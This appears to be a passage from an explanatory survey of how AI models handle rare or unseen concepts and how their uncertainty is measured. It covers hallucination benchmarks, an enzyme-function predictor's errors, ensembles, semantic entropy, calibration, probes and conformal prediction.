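Testing models on rare concepts is hard because someone has to know the right answers, so Jung and Gonen propose using invented concepts instead. To check this substitute, they compared how often models abstained on invented concepts, on real concepts with at most 15 matches in Dolma, and on real concepts with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those on rare concepts and at 0.32 with those on common ones.

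The models that abstain most on invented names therefore also tend to abstain most on rare names. But two rates can be strongly correlated and still be far apart, so a model that fails on half of the invented names may not give false answers about half of the rare ones. What it says about a rare concept may even be correct. The benchmark tests the extreme case, where there are no relevant data, so it does not measure the error rate on rare topics.

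The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and answered without searching the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that newer chatbots that search the web often abstain because they find no matches for the name. They expect searching to help less with rare concepts that have a few matches.

### Enzymes of unknown function

Models trained on data other than language also make false inferences about poorly studied subjects. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and biologists classify their functions with four-part Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers. In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network called DeepECtransformer to predict these numbers from a protein's amino acid sequence. They had 22 million sequences, but far fewer for some EC numbers than for others. The network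 was better at predicting EC numbers that had more sequences, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between performance and number of sequences across 2,802 EC numbers.

Kim and colleagues then applied DeepECtransformer to *E. coli* proteins whose functions were not well established. It predicted EC numbers for 464 of them, and laboratory tests of three seemed to confirm the predictions. But the microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied one of the three for more than a decade and had already ruled out the predicted function, according to Thomas's *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026).

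In a much larger follow-up, *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025), de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues compared 453 of the predictions with databases and published research.

| Result of the check | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Published evidence refutes it | 119 |
| Repeats an EC number given to other proteins, apparently wrongly | 126 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
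| Correct, but less precise than existing knowledge | 27 |
| Correct, but already in the UniProt protein database | 136 |
| Correct, and missing from UniProt | 3 |

Some of the correct predictions came from leakage, meaning the training data already contained the answers. Of the 136 functions already in UniProt, 121 had the same EC number there, and 87% of those were in the version of the database used for training. Leakage made the model look better than it was, but it can't explain the 245 wrong predictions in the first two rows, which were 54% of all predictions and 77% of those not already in UniProt.

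The 126 repeated labels are the errors that look most like a result of sparse data. For example, the model labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, although none of them resembles that family and experiments have shown that 8 have a different function. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when the model can't tell functions apart, it predicts those that were frequent in its training data. This would resemble the default predictions that image classifiers make on unfamiliar pictures. Their analysis of the model's inputs fits this idea, since correct predictions depended strongly on a few positions in the protein's sequence, while wrong ones hardly depended on any. However, the researchers did not test whether the most repeated labels were also the most common in training.

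In 42 of the 119 refuted predictions, the model gave a protein the function of a paralog, a related protein that arose by gene duplication and may have a different function. This error resembles overshadowing in language models.

Other errors occurred because the model received only a protein's sequence and had no information about the rest of the cell. For example, it identified one *E. coli* protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* doesn't produce. A biologist would reject this at once. More training sequences of the same kind might not have prevented the error.

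The protein that de Crécy-Lagard had studied is YciO. Kim and colleagues detected the predicted activity in a test tube, but it was more than 10,000 times weaker than that of the *E. coli* enzyme known to have this function, and YciO does not perform the function in living cells. DeepECtransformer gave this prediction a score of 0.91 out of 1. It gave a score of 0.63 to its prediction for YgfF, the only one of the three laboratory-tested predictions that de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accepted.

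## Measuring uncertainty by disagreement

DeepECtransformer's score of 0.91 for YciO shows that a model's confidence in a single prediction can be a poor guide to whether it is right. An alternative is to collect several predictions for the same input and check whether they agree. These can come from separately trained models, from altered copies of one model, or from asking a language model the same question repeatedly. The predictions should agree when the training data determine the answer, but may differ when they don't.

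### Ensembles

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train a network several times from different random starting values. Suppose each of the resulting models predicts a value and a variance, which is its estimate of how widely outcomes will scatter around that value. The ensemble's total variance then splits into two parts, as Elmer sets out in *Accuracy and Uncertainties in ML*:

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their predictions.

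The table shows five models forecasting the maximum temperature in two towns, one with a long weather record and one with hardly any.

| | Long record | Hardly any record |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions (°C) | 20, 21, 20, 19, 20 | 14, 26, 20, 17, 23 |
| Variance from each model | 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 |
| Average variance within models | 4 | 4 |
| Variance between predictions | 0.4 | 18 |
| Total variance | 4.4 | 22 |

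The average prediction is 20°C for both towns. The variance within the models reflects aleatoric uncertainty, since the weather would vary from day to day however long the record was. The variance between the models reflects epistemic uncertainty, and it is 45 times as large for the town with hardly any record. A typical error should be about 2.1°C in the first town and 4.7°C in the second.

The variance between models' predictions should grow where data are sparse, because training pushes the models to agree only on the training examples. The curves *x*, *x*² and *x*³ all fit the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the variance between their predictions is about 0.02 halfway between the points and 104 at *x* = 3. A Gaussian process's variance also grows with distance from the data.

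But models can agree and still be wrong. If the first town's true maximum turned out to be 32°C, the five predictions and their variance would be the same. Ensemble members usually share their training data and design, so they tend to share mistaken assumptions, as Sun and colleagues' five weather models did with Hurricane Lee. In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification*, Farris, Telari and colleagues (2025) report that ensembles are sometimes overconfident in regions that the training data represent poorly.

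Default predictions could make this worse. If all the members default to the training average when an input is very unfamiliar, they might agree more closely even though the training data are less relevant.

Ensembles also cover only some sources of uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for deep learning*, by Van Leeuwen, Chiu and Yang, lists four: the input data, the training and test data, the network's weights, and imperfections in the model. Retraining from new starting values changes only the weights.

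### Altering a trained network

Training five large networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. An approach that takes less computation is to train a single network and then make small changes to its weights. If a change barely affects the fit to the training data but alters a prediction a lot, the data do not determine that prediction.

The test has to compare predictions, because differences in weights alone mean little. In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) points out that uncertainty about weights can persist even when the data fully determine the function. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn computes 6*x* whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. No amount of data can distinguish the two pairs, because both give the same predictions.

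Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, treat the trained weights as the centre of a bell curve in many dimensions. The curve is narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply, since even a small change there would spoil the fit. In each direction the variance is

1 / (βλ + 1/σ₀²),

where λ is the curvature of the loss, σ₀² is the prior variance of the weights and β sets how much the data count. A network with a million weights has a million directions, so Edeling and Coveney keep only the few with the highest curvature. They make random changes along those directions and run the altered networks to get a range of predictions.

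In standard Bayesian statistics, β grows with the number of training examples, but Edeling and Coveney prefer a version in which it doesn't. With 1,000 examples, a noise variance of 0.01, and λ and σ₀² both equal to 1, the standard variance is 1/100,001, or about 0.00001, and theirs is 1/101, or about 0.01. They prefer theirs because the standard version allows so little variation in the steepest directions that the error bars are wide enough only if many flatter directions are included. Large changes along those flatter directions can distort the predictions.

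In a test of the method on 1,030 concrete samples, a network with about a million weights predicted each sample's strength. Three directions were enough for its 90% intervals to contain at least 90% of the strengths in a held-out set. With 50 directions, the standard version's intervals contained only about 60%.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Edeling and Coveney added directions until the intervals covered 90% of the held-out set. That coverage was their stopping rule, not an independent test. The held-out samples also came from the same dataset as the training samples, so the result doesn't show that the intervals would widen for an unfamiliar kind of concrete. They might not, because the training data constrain the steepest directions best, and a prediction about an unfamiliar kind may depend on the flat directions that the method leaves out. β also doesn't depend on the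 number of examples, so adding data doesn't by itself shrink the variance, although it should shrink epistemic uncertainty.

The network most like a language model that the method has been tested on is small, with 1.6 million weights, and writes molecules as strings of characters. Of 10,000 strings, 8,692 described valid molecules with the original weights, but only 4,435 did after the weights were changed along three directions. Edeling and Coveney describe this test as a study of the network's sensitivity, and they leave language models fine-tuned for particular tasks to future work. Coveney's co-author Highfield (2026) writes in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

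### Semantic entropy

A language model can give different answers to the same question without any change to its weights, because it usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Semantic entropy measures how much these answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues published a test of it in *Nature* in 2024. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) recounts that the test targeted confabulations, which are fluent wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The method was not meant to catch misconceptions that a model has learned from its training text.

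*HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. The first step is to ask the same question several times. The second is to group the answers by meaning, using another model that judges whether one sentence implies another. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It is Paris" would form one group, but "born in Paris" and "born in France" would not, because someone born in France may come from Lyon. The last step is to find each group's share of the answers, *p*, and compute the entropy:

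*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

If ten answers form groups of 4, 3 and 3, then

*H* = −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.53 + 1.04 = 1.57 bits.

If nine of ten answers share a meaning and the tenth differs, the entropy is 0.47 bits. It is zero if all ten share a meaning and 3.32 bits if all ten differ. DeepSeek-V3's three different wrong birthdays would score 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers.

Without the grouping step, paraphrases would count as disagreement. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) gives the example of two models asked for the capital of France. One names cities at random, and the other gives several versions of "It is Paris". Entropy computed over the wordings can be similar for both, although only the first model is uncertain.

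Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms. A well-informed model asked to name a French river could give ten different correct answers. More generally, *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) points out that semantic entropy does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Testing whether the probabilities are stable

Vipulanandan and colleagues at the University of Miami use both a model's answers and the probabilities it assigned to them. In their example, a model gave ten answers to the question of which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It said Saudi Arabia five times and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each.

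The entropy depends on how one weights these answers. If each answer counts equally, Saudi Arabia's share is 50% and the entropy is 2.16 bits. The Miami calculation adds up the probabilities of all ten answers, so it includes Saudi Arabia's probability five times. This raises its share to 89% and lowers the entropy to 0.75 bits. Including the probability of each distinct answer only once would give a share of 61% and an entropy of 1.80 bits. Each method therefore needs its own threshold for flagging answers.

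The team's new step is to estimate how stable each probability is. They represent the probabilities as a wave function, using mathematics from quantum physics, and calculate how much a small disturbance would change it. The method then shifts unstable probabilities towards greater uncertainty and leaves stable ones almost unchanged. In the example, Saudi Arabia's share fell from 88.8% to 85.9%. Entropy, which the team measures with a slightly different formula, −log Σ *p*², rose from 0.34 to 0.43 bits.

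Vipulanandan and colleagues ran 116 experiments on three sets of factual questions and one set of mathematical word problems. They used eight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, some compressed to run on cheaper hardware. In most comparisons, their method separated right answers from wrong ones better than plain semantic entropy and other existing methods. They summarise the results as win rates, which do not measure the size of the improvements.

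They acknowledge that larger models may behave differently and that the method needs token probabilities, which some companies do not reveal. A more basic limit is that the groups' shares always add to 100%, so if all ten answers have the same meaning, their group has a share of 100% with or without the adjustment, and the entropy should remain zero.

### Answers not yet sampled

A sample of ten answers may miss some that the model would give if asked again. According to Finance.ua's news report *Вчені розробили метод, який може навчити ШІ казати «я не знаю»*, the Miami team also estimates the probability of answers the model has not yet given. But the 116 experiments tested the adjustment for unstable probabilities, so they don't show that estimating unseen answers helps.

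*Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) applies the Good-Turing estimate to sampled answers instead of training examples, and combines it with a measure of how similar the answers are. The paper found that its correction helped most when there were very few samples.

In the oil example, five of the ten answers appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate alone gives a 50% chance that the next answer will be new. But the probabilities the model assigned to the six distinct answers add up to 0.94, which leaves at most 6% for any other answer. Ten samples are too few for a count like this to be reliable, and token probabilities are a better guide where available.

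When all the answers agree, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, because no meaning came up only once. The correction therefore can't flag a model that repeats the same wrong answer.

### Comparative tests

Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

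Semantic entropy's results vary widely. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), it scored 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another when tested on the small model Llama 3.2 1B. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on seven sets of tasks, using models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4. The last column is for TopK, a method based on token probabilities.

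| Task | Semantic entropy | Corrected for unseen answers | Graded similarity | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law knowledge | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Questions about a short text | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy did no better than chance on four of the seven sets, and correcting for unseen answers made almost no difference. Often all the sampled answers fell into one group, so the entropy was zero. Among questions that led to hallucinations, this happened for 39% of the ambiguous questions and 99% of the financial summaries.

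However, answers in the same group did not always have the same meaning. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and did not check whether the answers implied each other. Two financial summaries that differ in one figure can have very similar embeddings. The graded method, which uses the same comparisons but does not sort answers into groups, scored 0.75 on financial summaries, where ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.49. It must have detected differences that the grouping had hidden. The 99% figure therefore probably overestimates how often the model repeated the same error.

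No method was best on every task and model. Each set had 200 or fewer examples, so many of the differences between the leading methods could be due to chance.

### When every answer is the same wrong one

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of a consistent error. The model answers a question once by always picking the most probable token, then 15 more times by random sampling. The error is consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and imply each other.

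In tests of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were consistent. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, since a wrong answer that never varies has an entropy near zero, as most right answers do.

Tan and colleagues also counted errors in Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. In larger models, varying errors were much rarer, while consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes, so semantic entropy will miss a larger share of those mistakes.

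The number of errors that count as consistent depends partly on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be picked than at the normal temperature of 1. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Fifteen samples would all give the first answer 21% of the time. At 0.5, that answer's probability rises to about 99%, and all 15 samples would give it 83% of the time. Some errors that looked consistent in these tests might therefore have varied at a higher temperature. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) likewise warns that consistency checks can fail if the samples lack diversity.

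A model's answers can also agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. This figure is approximate because students on a graduate course collected the data without recording the exact model versions. The questions were multiple-choice, and part of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29%.

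Althoubi's own experiment used Qwen3 models, which can run with or without step-by-step reasoning on the same weights. Models of two sizes answered every question in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, the probability rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made wrong answers less common. Because the weights were the same in both modes, the extra agreement among wrong answers can't mean that the model had learned more about those questions.

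These rates cover mixed sets of questions and do not isolate rare facts, which could lead to either kind of error. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, its guesses will probably vary, and semantic entropy will be high. If a common fact overshadows the right answer, the model may repeat the common fact every time, so semantic entropy will be low. The confident wrong answers that Tong and colleagues found on TriviaQA would often show little disagreement too. Semantic entropy should therefore detect a complete lack of information better than it detects overshadowing.

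### Asking other models

Different models often make different consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A second model might therefore expose errors that repeated sampling misses.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with one another and with those of other models. They define

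epistemic uncertainty = similarity among its own answers − similarity to all the models' answers.

If a model always gives the same answer, the first term is 1, but the epistemic uncertainty is still 0.6 if the average similarity to all the models' answers is only 0.4. To get the total uncertainty, Hamidieh and colleagues add the variation among the model's own answers, which they call aleatoric. That label is misleading for a question about a birthday, where the answers vary because the model lacks knowledge.

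They tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation within a model, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. Two answers from each of the five models gave a better measure of uncertainty overall than ten answers from one model. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions.

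Choosing models from different developers is important. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that copies of one model with added noise can be almost identical, so they may all repeat its errors. The same concern applies to models made by altering a trained network's weights.

Even models from different developers may have the same gaps, because large text collections tend to cover the same subjects poorly. If a common fact overshadows a rare one in every collection, models trained on different collections could still agree on a wrong answer. The method will also flag a right answer as uncertain if only one of five models has learned a rare fact, because the other four will disagree with it.

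### The cost of repeated answers

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that semantic entropy always requires several answers to the same question. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. Grouping them by meaning takes up to 90 further checks, because ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair needs a check in both directions. Generating two answers from each of five models takes about as much computation as generating ten from one if the models are similar in size, but it requires keeping all five running.

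Comparing only two answers takes much less compute but misses more errors. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Two samples will disagree 42% of the time, while ten samples will include both answers 97% of the time. If the model gives the first wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will still all agree about 60% of the time.

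## Confidence scores, calibration and the decision to abstain

Computing a confidence score for a single answer takes less computation than comparing repeated answers. The score can come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from a percentage the model writes when asked how sure it is, or from a small classifier applied to the model's internal state. But nobody can tell how far to trust the score without checking it against cases with known answers, which are hardest to find for rare subjects.

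### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. For example, if the answers in one band have an average confidence of 0.9 and 55% of them are right, the gap in that band is 0.35.

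A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to trust. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model can reach a calibration error of zero by giving every answer the same confidence. If it gets 70% of questions right and always reports 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong answers have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

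Scores can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every right answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the AUROC is 1, even if most of the answers are wrong. Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix because, with enough labelled cases, one can replace each score with the accuracy observed at that score. This adjustment cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

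*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ten scores on PopQA, the set of trivia questions about subjects of varying popularity. The table shows four of them, averaged over ordinary instruction-tuned models and over reasoning models.

| Score | Calibration error (ordinary) | AUROC (ordinary) | Calibration error (reasoning) | AUROC (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
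| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Hidden Score | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.55 |

Hidden Score has by far the lowest calibration error of the four but ranks answers hardly better than chance, so choosing a method by calibration alone would lead to the wrong choice. The paper also tested Platt scaling, a standard way of adjusting scores to fit labelled cases. For ordinary models, its calibration error was 0.26, compared with 0.41 for token probabilities, and both had an AUROC of 0.83. For reasoning models, its calibration error was slightly higher than that of token probabilities.

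### Token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, its probability is 0.45. The model has to compute the token probabilities anyway, so using their product as a confidence score takes almost no extra computation.

Token probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. Different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them, and a long answer tends to score lower than an equally reliable short one. This may partly explain why token probabilities ranked PopQA answers well but were poorly calibrated.

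Token probabilities are lower for rarer subjects. *TailNLG* (2026) tested models on turning structured data about people, places and companies into sentences. Perplexity, which rises as token probabilities fall, was higher for little-documented subjects such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel than for well-documented ones such as London. But the task supplied the facts, so the higher perplexity may reflect unfamiliar names more than missing knowledge.

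### Stated confidence

Users can ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, even if its developer hides the token probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated an average confidence of 88% across several sets of questions. They were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but their confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the question. When one test accepted answers within a generous margin of 20 years, models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time, so they can be underconfident on easy questions.

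Models usually overstate their confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities on the same questions. Google's small Gemma 3 4B was right only 16% of the time, and its calibration error implies that its stated confidence averaged about 94%. In the worst cases, accuracy was low and the probabilities were spread over many possible tokens, a sign of uncertainty that the stated confidence didn't reflect.

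*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which stated confidence did better than token probabilities for some instruction-tuned models. The newer results on PopQA suggest that nobody should assume stated confidence will do better without testing it.

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested language models separately on more common and rarer diseases. They gave the models the recorded findings of 2,000 real patients, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for the five most likely diseases with a confidence score for each. For diseases that affect at least 1 person in 100,000, seven of eight small open models ranked the correct disease first in 33% to 41% of cases. For rarer ("ultra-rare") diseases, none of the eight did so in more than 4.6% of cases.

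The models' stated confidence did not fall to match and remained far too high on the ultra-rare diseases. How well it separated right answers from wrong ones varied by model, from near chance to an AUROC of 0.90. Llama 3.1 8B gave its highest confidence to 92% of these cases, so its confidence scores could not be used to identify the few it had got right.

Rare diseases here are those with few patients, though they may still appear in many training documents. Jiang and colleagues still found the gap in accuracy when they compared diseases that appeared about equally often in text, but they had too few matched pairs to rule out differences in training data as the cause.

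Users also judge confidence from wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examined multiple-choice exam answers that models had expressed with strong certainty. GPT-4o got 15% of these answers wrong, Llama 3.1 70B 39% and Llama 3.1 8B 49%. The two Llama models were about as accurate when they hedged as when they didn't. GPT-4o's error rate on these answers was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, its highest rate among the languages tested. Mandarin text is plentiful, so sparse data alone probably don't explain the difference between languages.

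### Probes as detectors

A probe can also predict whether an answer is wrong. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the usual formula:

probability of hallucination = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *u*)).

Here *u* is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer and one token, and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to answers already marked as right or wrong, and leave the language model unchanged. They can apply a probe before or after the model answers, so it can flag a question before the model has written anything.

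Probes do very well on data like their training data. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), their AUROC was 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA, the hardest of four benchmarks, and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, where methods based on repeated sampling were near chance. A simple probe in Lee, Seo and Lim's *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reached 0.952 on models of about 7 billion parameters. Almost all of the signal lay along one direction in the model's internal state, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance.

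These scores may not carry over to new subjects. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested probes on datasets they weren't trained on, and they performed close to randomly, even when the questions and answers were similar to those in the training dataset. The paper suggests that the probes had picked up cues specific to one dataset. A near-perfect AUROC on HaluEval-QA might therefore partly reflect a superficial difference between the dataset's right and wrong answers.

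A probe is also a model trained on examples, so it has to extrapolate when a question differs from those examples. If few of its labelled answers concern rare subjects, it may fail on the same questions as the language model it is supposed to check.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can train a model to state better numbers by scoring the confidence as well as the answer. A natural choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *c*, the expected penalty is

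*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*².

The slope of this average penalty with respect to *c* is 2(*c* − *p*), so the penalty is smallest when *c* equals *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.33 for an exaggerated 90%.

Several training methods aim to improve the confidence estimates that models state. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* describes LoVeC, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer. Another method, ADVICE, is based on the finding that models are overconfident partly because the number they state doesn't depend enough on the answer they gave.

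Such training can only bring out information that the model has. If nothing in its internal state distinguishes the rare facts it has learned from those it hasn't, it gets the best Brier score by stating its average accuracy on these facts as its confidence for each one. Its confidence would then be calibrated but wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check. Better confidence estimates also don't reduce false statements unless they are used, for example to withhold doubtful answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

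### Why rare subjects are hard to check

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 20 answers about rare diseases and gets 16 right. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 16 or fewer right in 13% of such tests, and one that is right only 70% of the time would get 16 or more right in 24%. Twenty answers are therefore too few to distinguish a well-calibrated model from one that overstates its confidence by 20 points. A test with 2,000 labelled answers would easily be large enough, but a rare disease may not have that many recorded patients.

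Pooling rare cases with common ones hides the problem, because the common cases dominate the average. Pooling different rare diseases enlarges the sample, but a great many cases are still needed. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy on the most confident tenth of ultra-rare cases would require about 26,600 such cases, while their whole collection has 4,780.

Even a perfect confidence score can't make up for a lack of right answers. If a model is right on a share *p* of cases and answers only a share *c* of them, its accuracy on the cases it answers can't exceed *p*/*c*. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases, so if it answered only 10% of them, its accuracy on those would be at most 46%. Across the eight small models, this limit ranged from 7% to 46%.

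The ceiling did not limit larger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 22.4% of the ultra-rare cases right when it reasoned before answering, so a perfect confidence score could in principle have selected a tenth of the cases with no errors. The 22.4% excludes some of the harder cases, for which the model returned no answer.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability, instead of attaching a confidence score to one answer. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, give the example of an amateur who can't name a plant but can pick it out from a short list.

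The method needs a trained classifier and a separate collection of labelled cases, called the calibration set. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, each case gets a score equal to one minus the probability the classifier gave to the right label, so higher scores mean worse predictions. The threshold is the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.85, the set for a new case includes every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15.

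This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the numbers are put in order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right label. This holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad classifier will produce large sets. In general, for *n* calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) gives the threshold's position as (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

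The guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 950 of 1,000 cases are common and 50 are rare. If the sets include the right label for 92% of the common cases and 52% of the rare ones, they include it for 874 + 26 = 900 cases, which meets the promised 90%. A user with a rare case has only a roughly even chance of getting a set that includes the right label, and can't tell this from the overall figure.

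One remedy is to compute a separate threshold for the rare group from its own calibration cases. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 cases. With 19, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest number in the group. With 18, the position is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th number. The guarantee then holds only if every set includes the rare label. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 cases.

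Ding and colleagues show what this does in practice, using photographs of 1,081 plant species, with thousands of images of some and a handful of others. The table shows their results when aiming for 90% coverage with one threshold for all species, a separate threshold for each, and a compromise they developed.

| Method | Average number of species in a set | Species covered less than half the time |
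|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.57 | 421 |
| Separate thresholds | 780 | 0 |
| Adjusted for prevalence | 2.57 | 180 |

The separate thresholds achieve the promised coverage for every species, but the sets are too large to be useful. The compromise divides the classifier's probability for each species by how common that species is, so a rare plant can enter the set with a lower probability. The correction for overshadowing works similarly, by removing the prior that favours the better-known Maria Keller. The compromise more than halves the number of badly covered species while adding only one species to the average set.

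The counts in the last column are rough because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test photographs. A species with only one test photograph can only have a measured coverage of 0% or 100%. The shortage of photographs of rare species therefore affects the classifier, the thresholds and the measurement of how well they work.

### Cases outside the training data

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Jiang and colleagues found that conformal prediction did not meet its guaranteed error rate on diseases absent from the calibration data. The problem is worse when an input belongs to none of the model's classes. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's VUMC News gives the example of a network trained on African mammals. The network can't label a South American jaguar "unknown", so it may confidently label the jaguar a leopard.

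One example is TRUECAM, a framework for classifying lung cancer that appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026. *New Framework Empowers AI to Recognize Its Own Limitations in Cancer Diagnosis* (Pkhakadze, 2026), published that October, probably describes the same system. The preprint *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A network classifies microscope slides of lung tissue as one of two types of cancer. TRUECAM changes the network so that slides that look different also stay apart in its internal features, and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process. It also discards parts of the slide that don't help to separate the two types. Conformal prediction then returns one type or both, and if it returns both, a pathologist should decide.

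Among patients who did have one of the two cancers, the framework with a 95% target referred about 15 to a pathologist and reduced the number misclassified from 14 to fewer than 4.

Zhang and colleagues then mixed in an equal number of patients with cancers of other organs. Without a filter, coverage fell from the intended 95% to 47.8%. This is close to the expected 47.5%, because neither label is right for half of the patients and coverage should be 95% for the other half.

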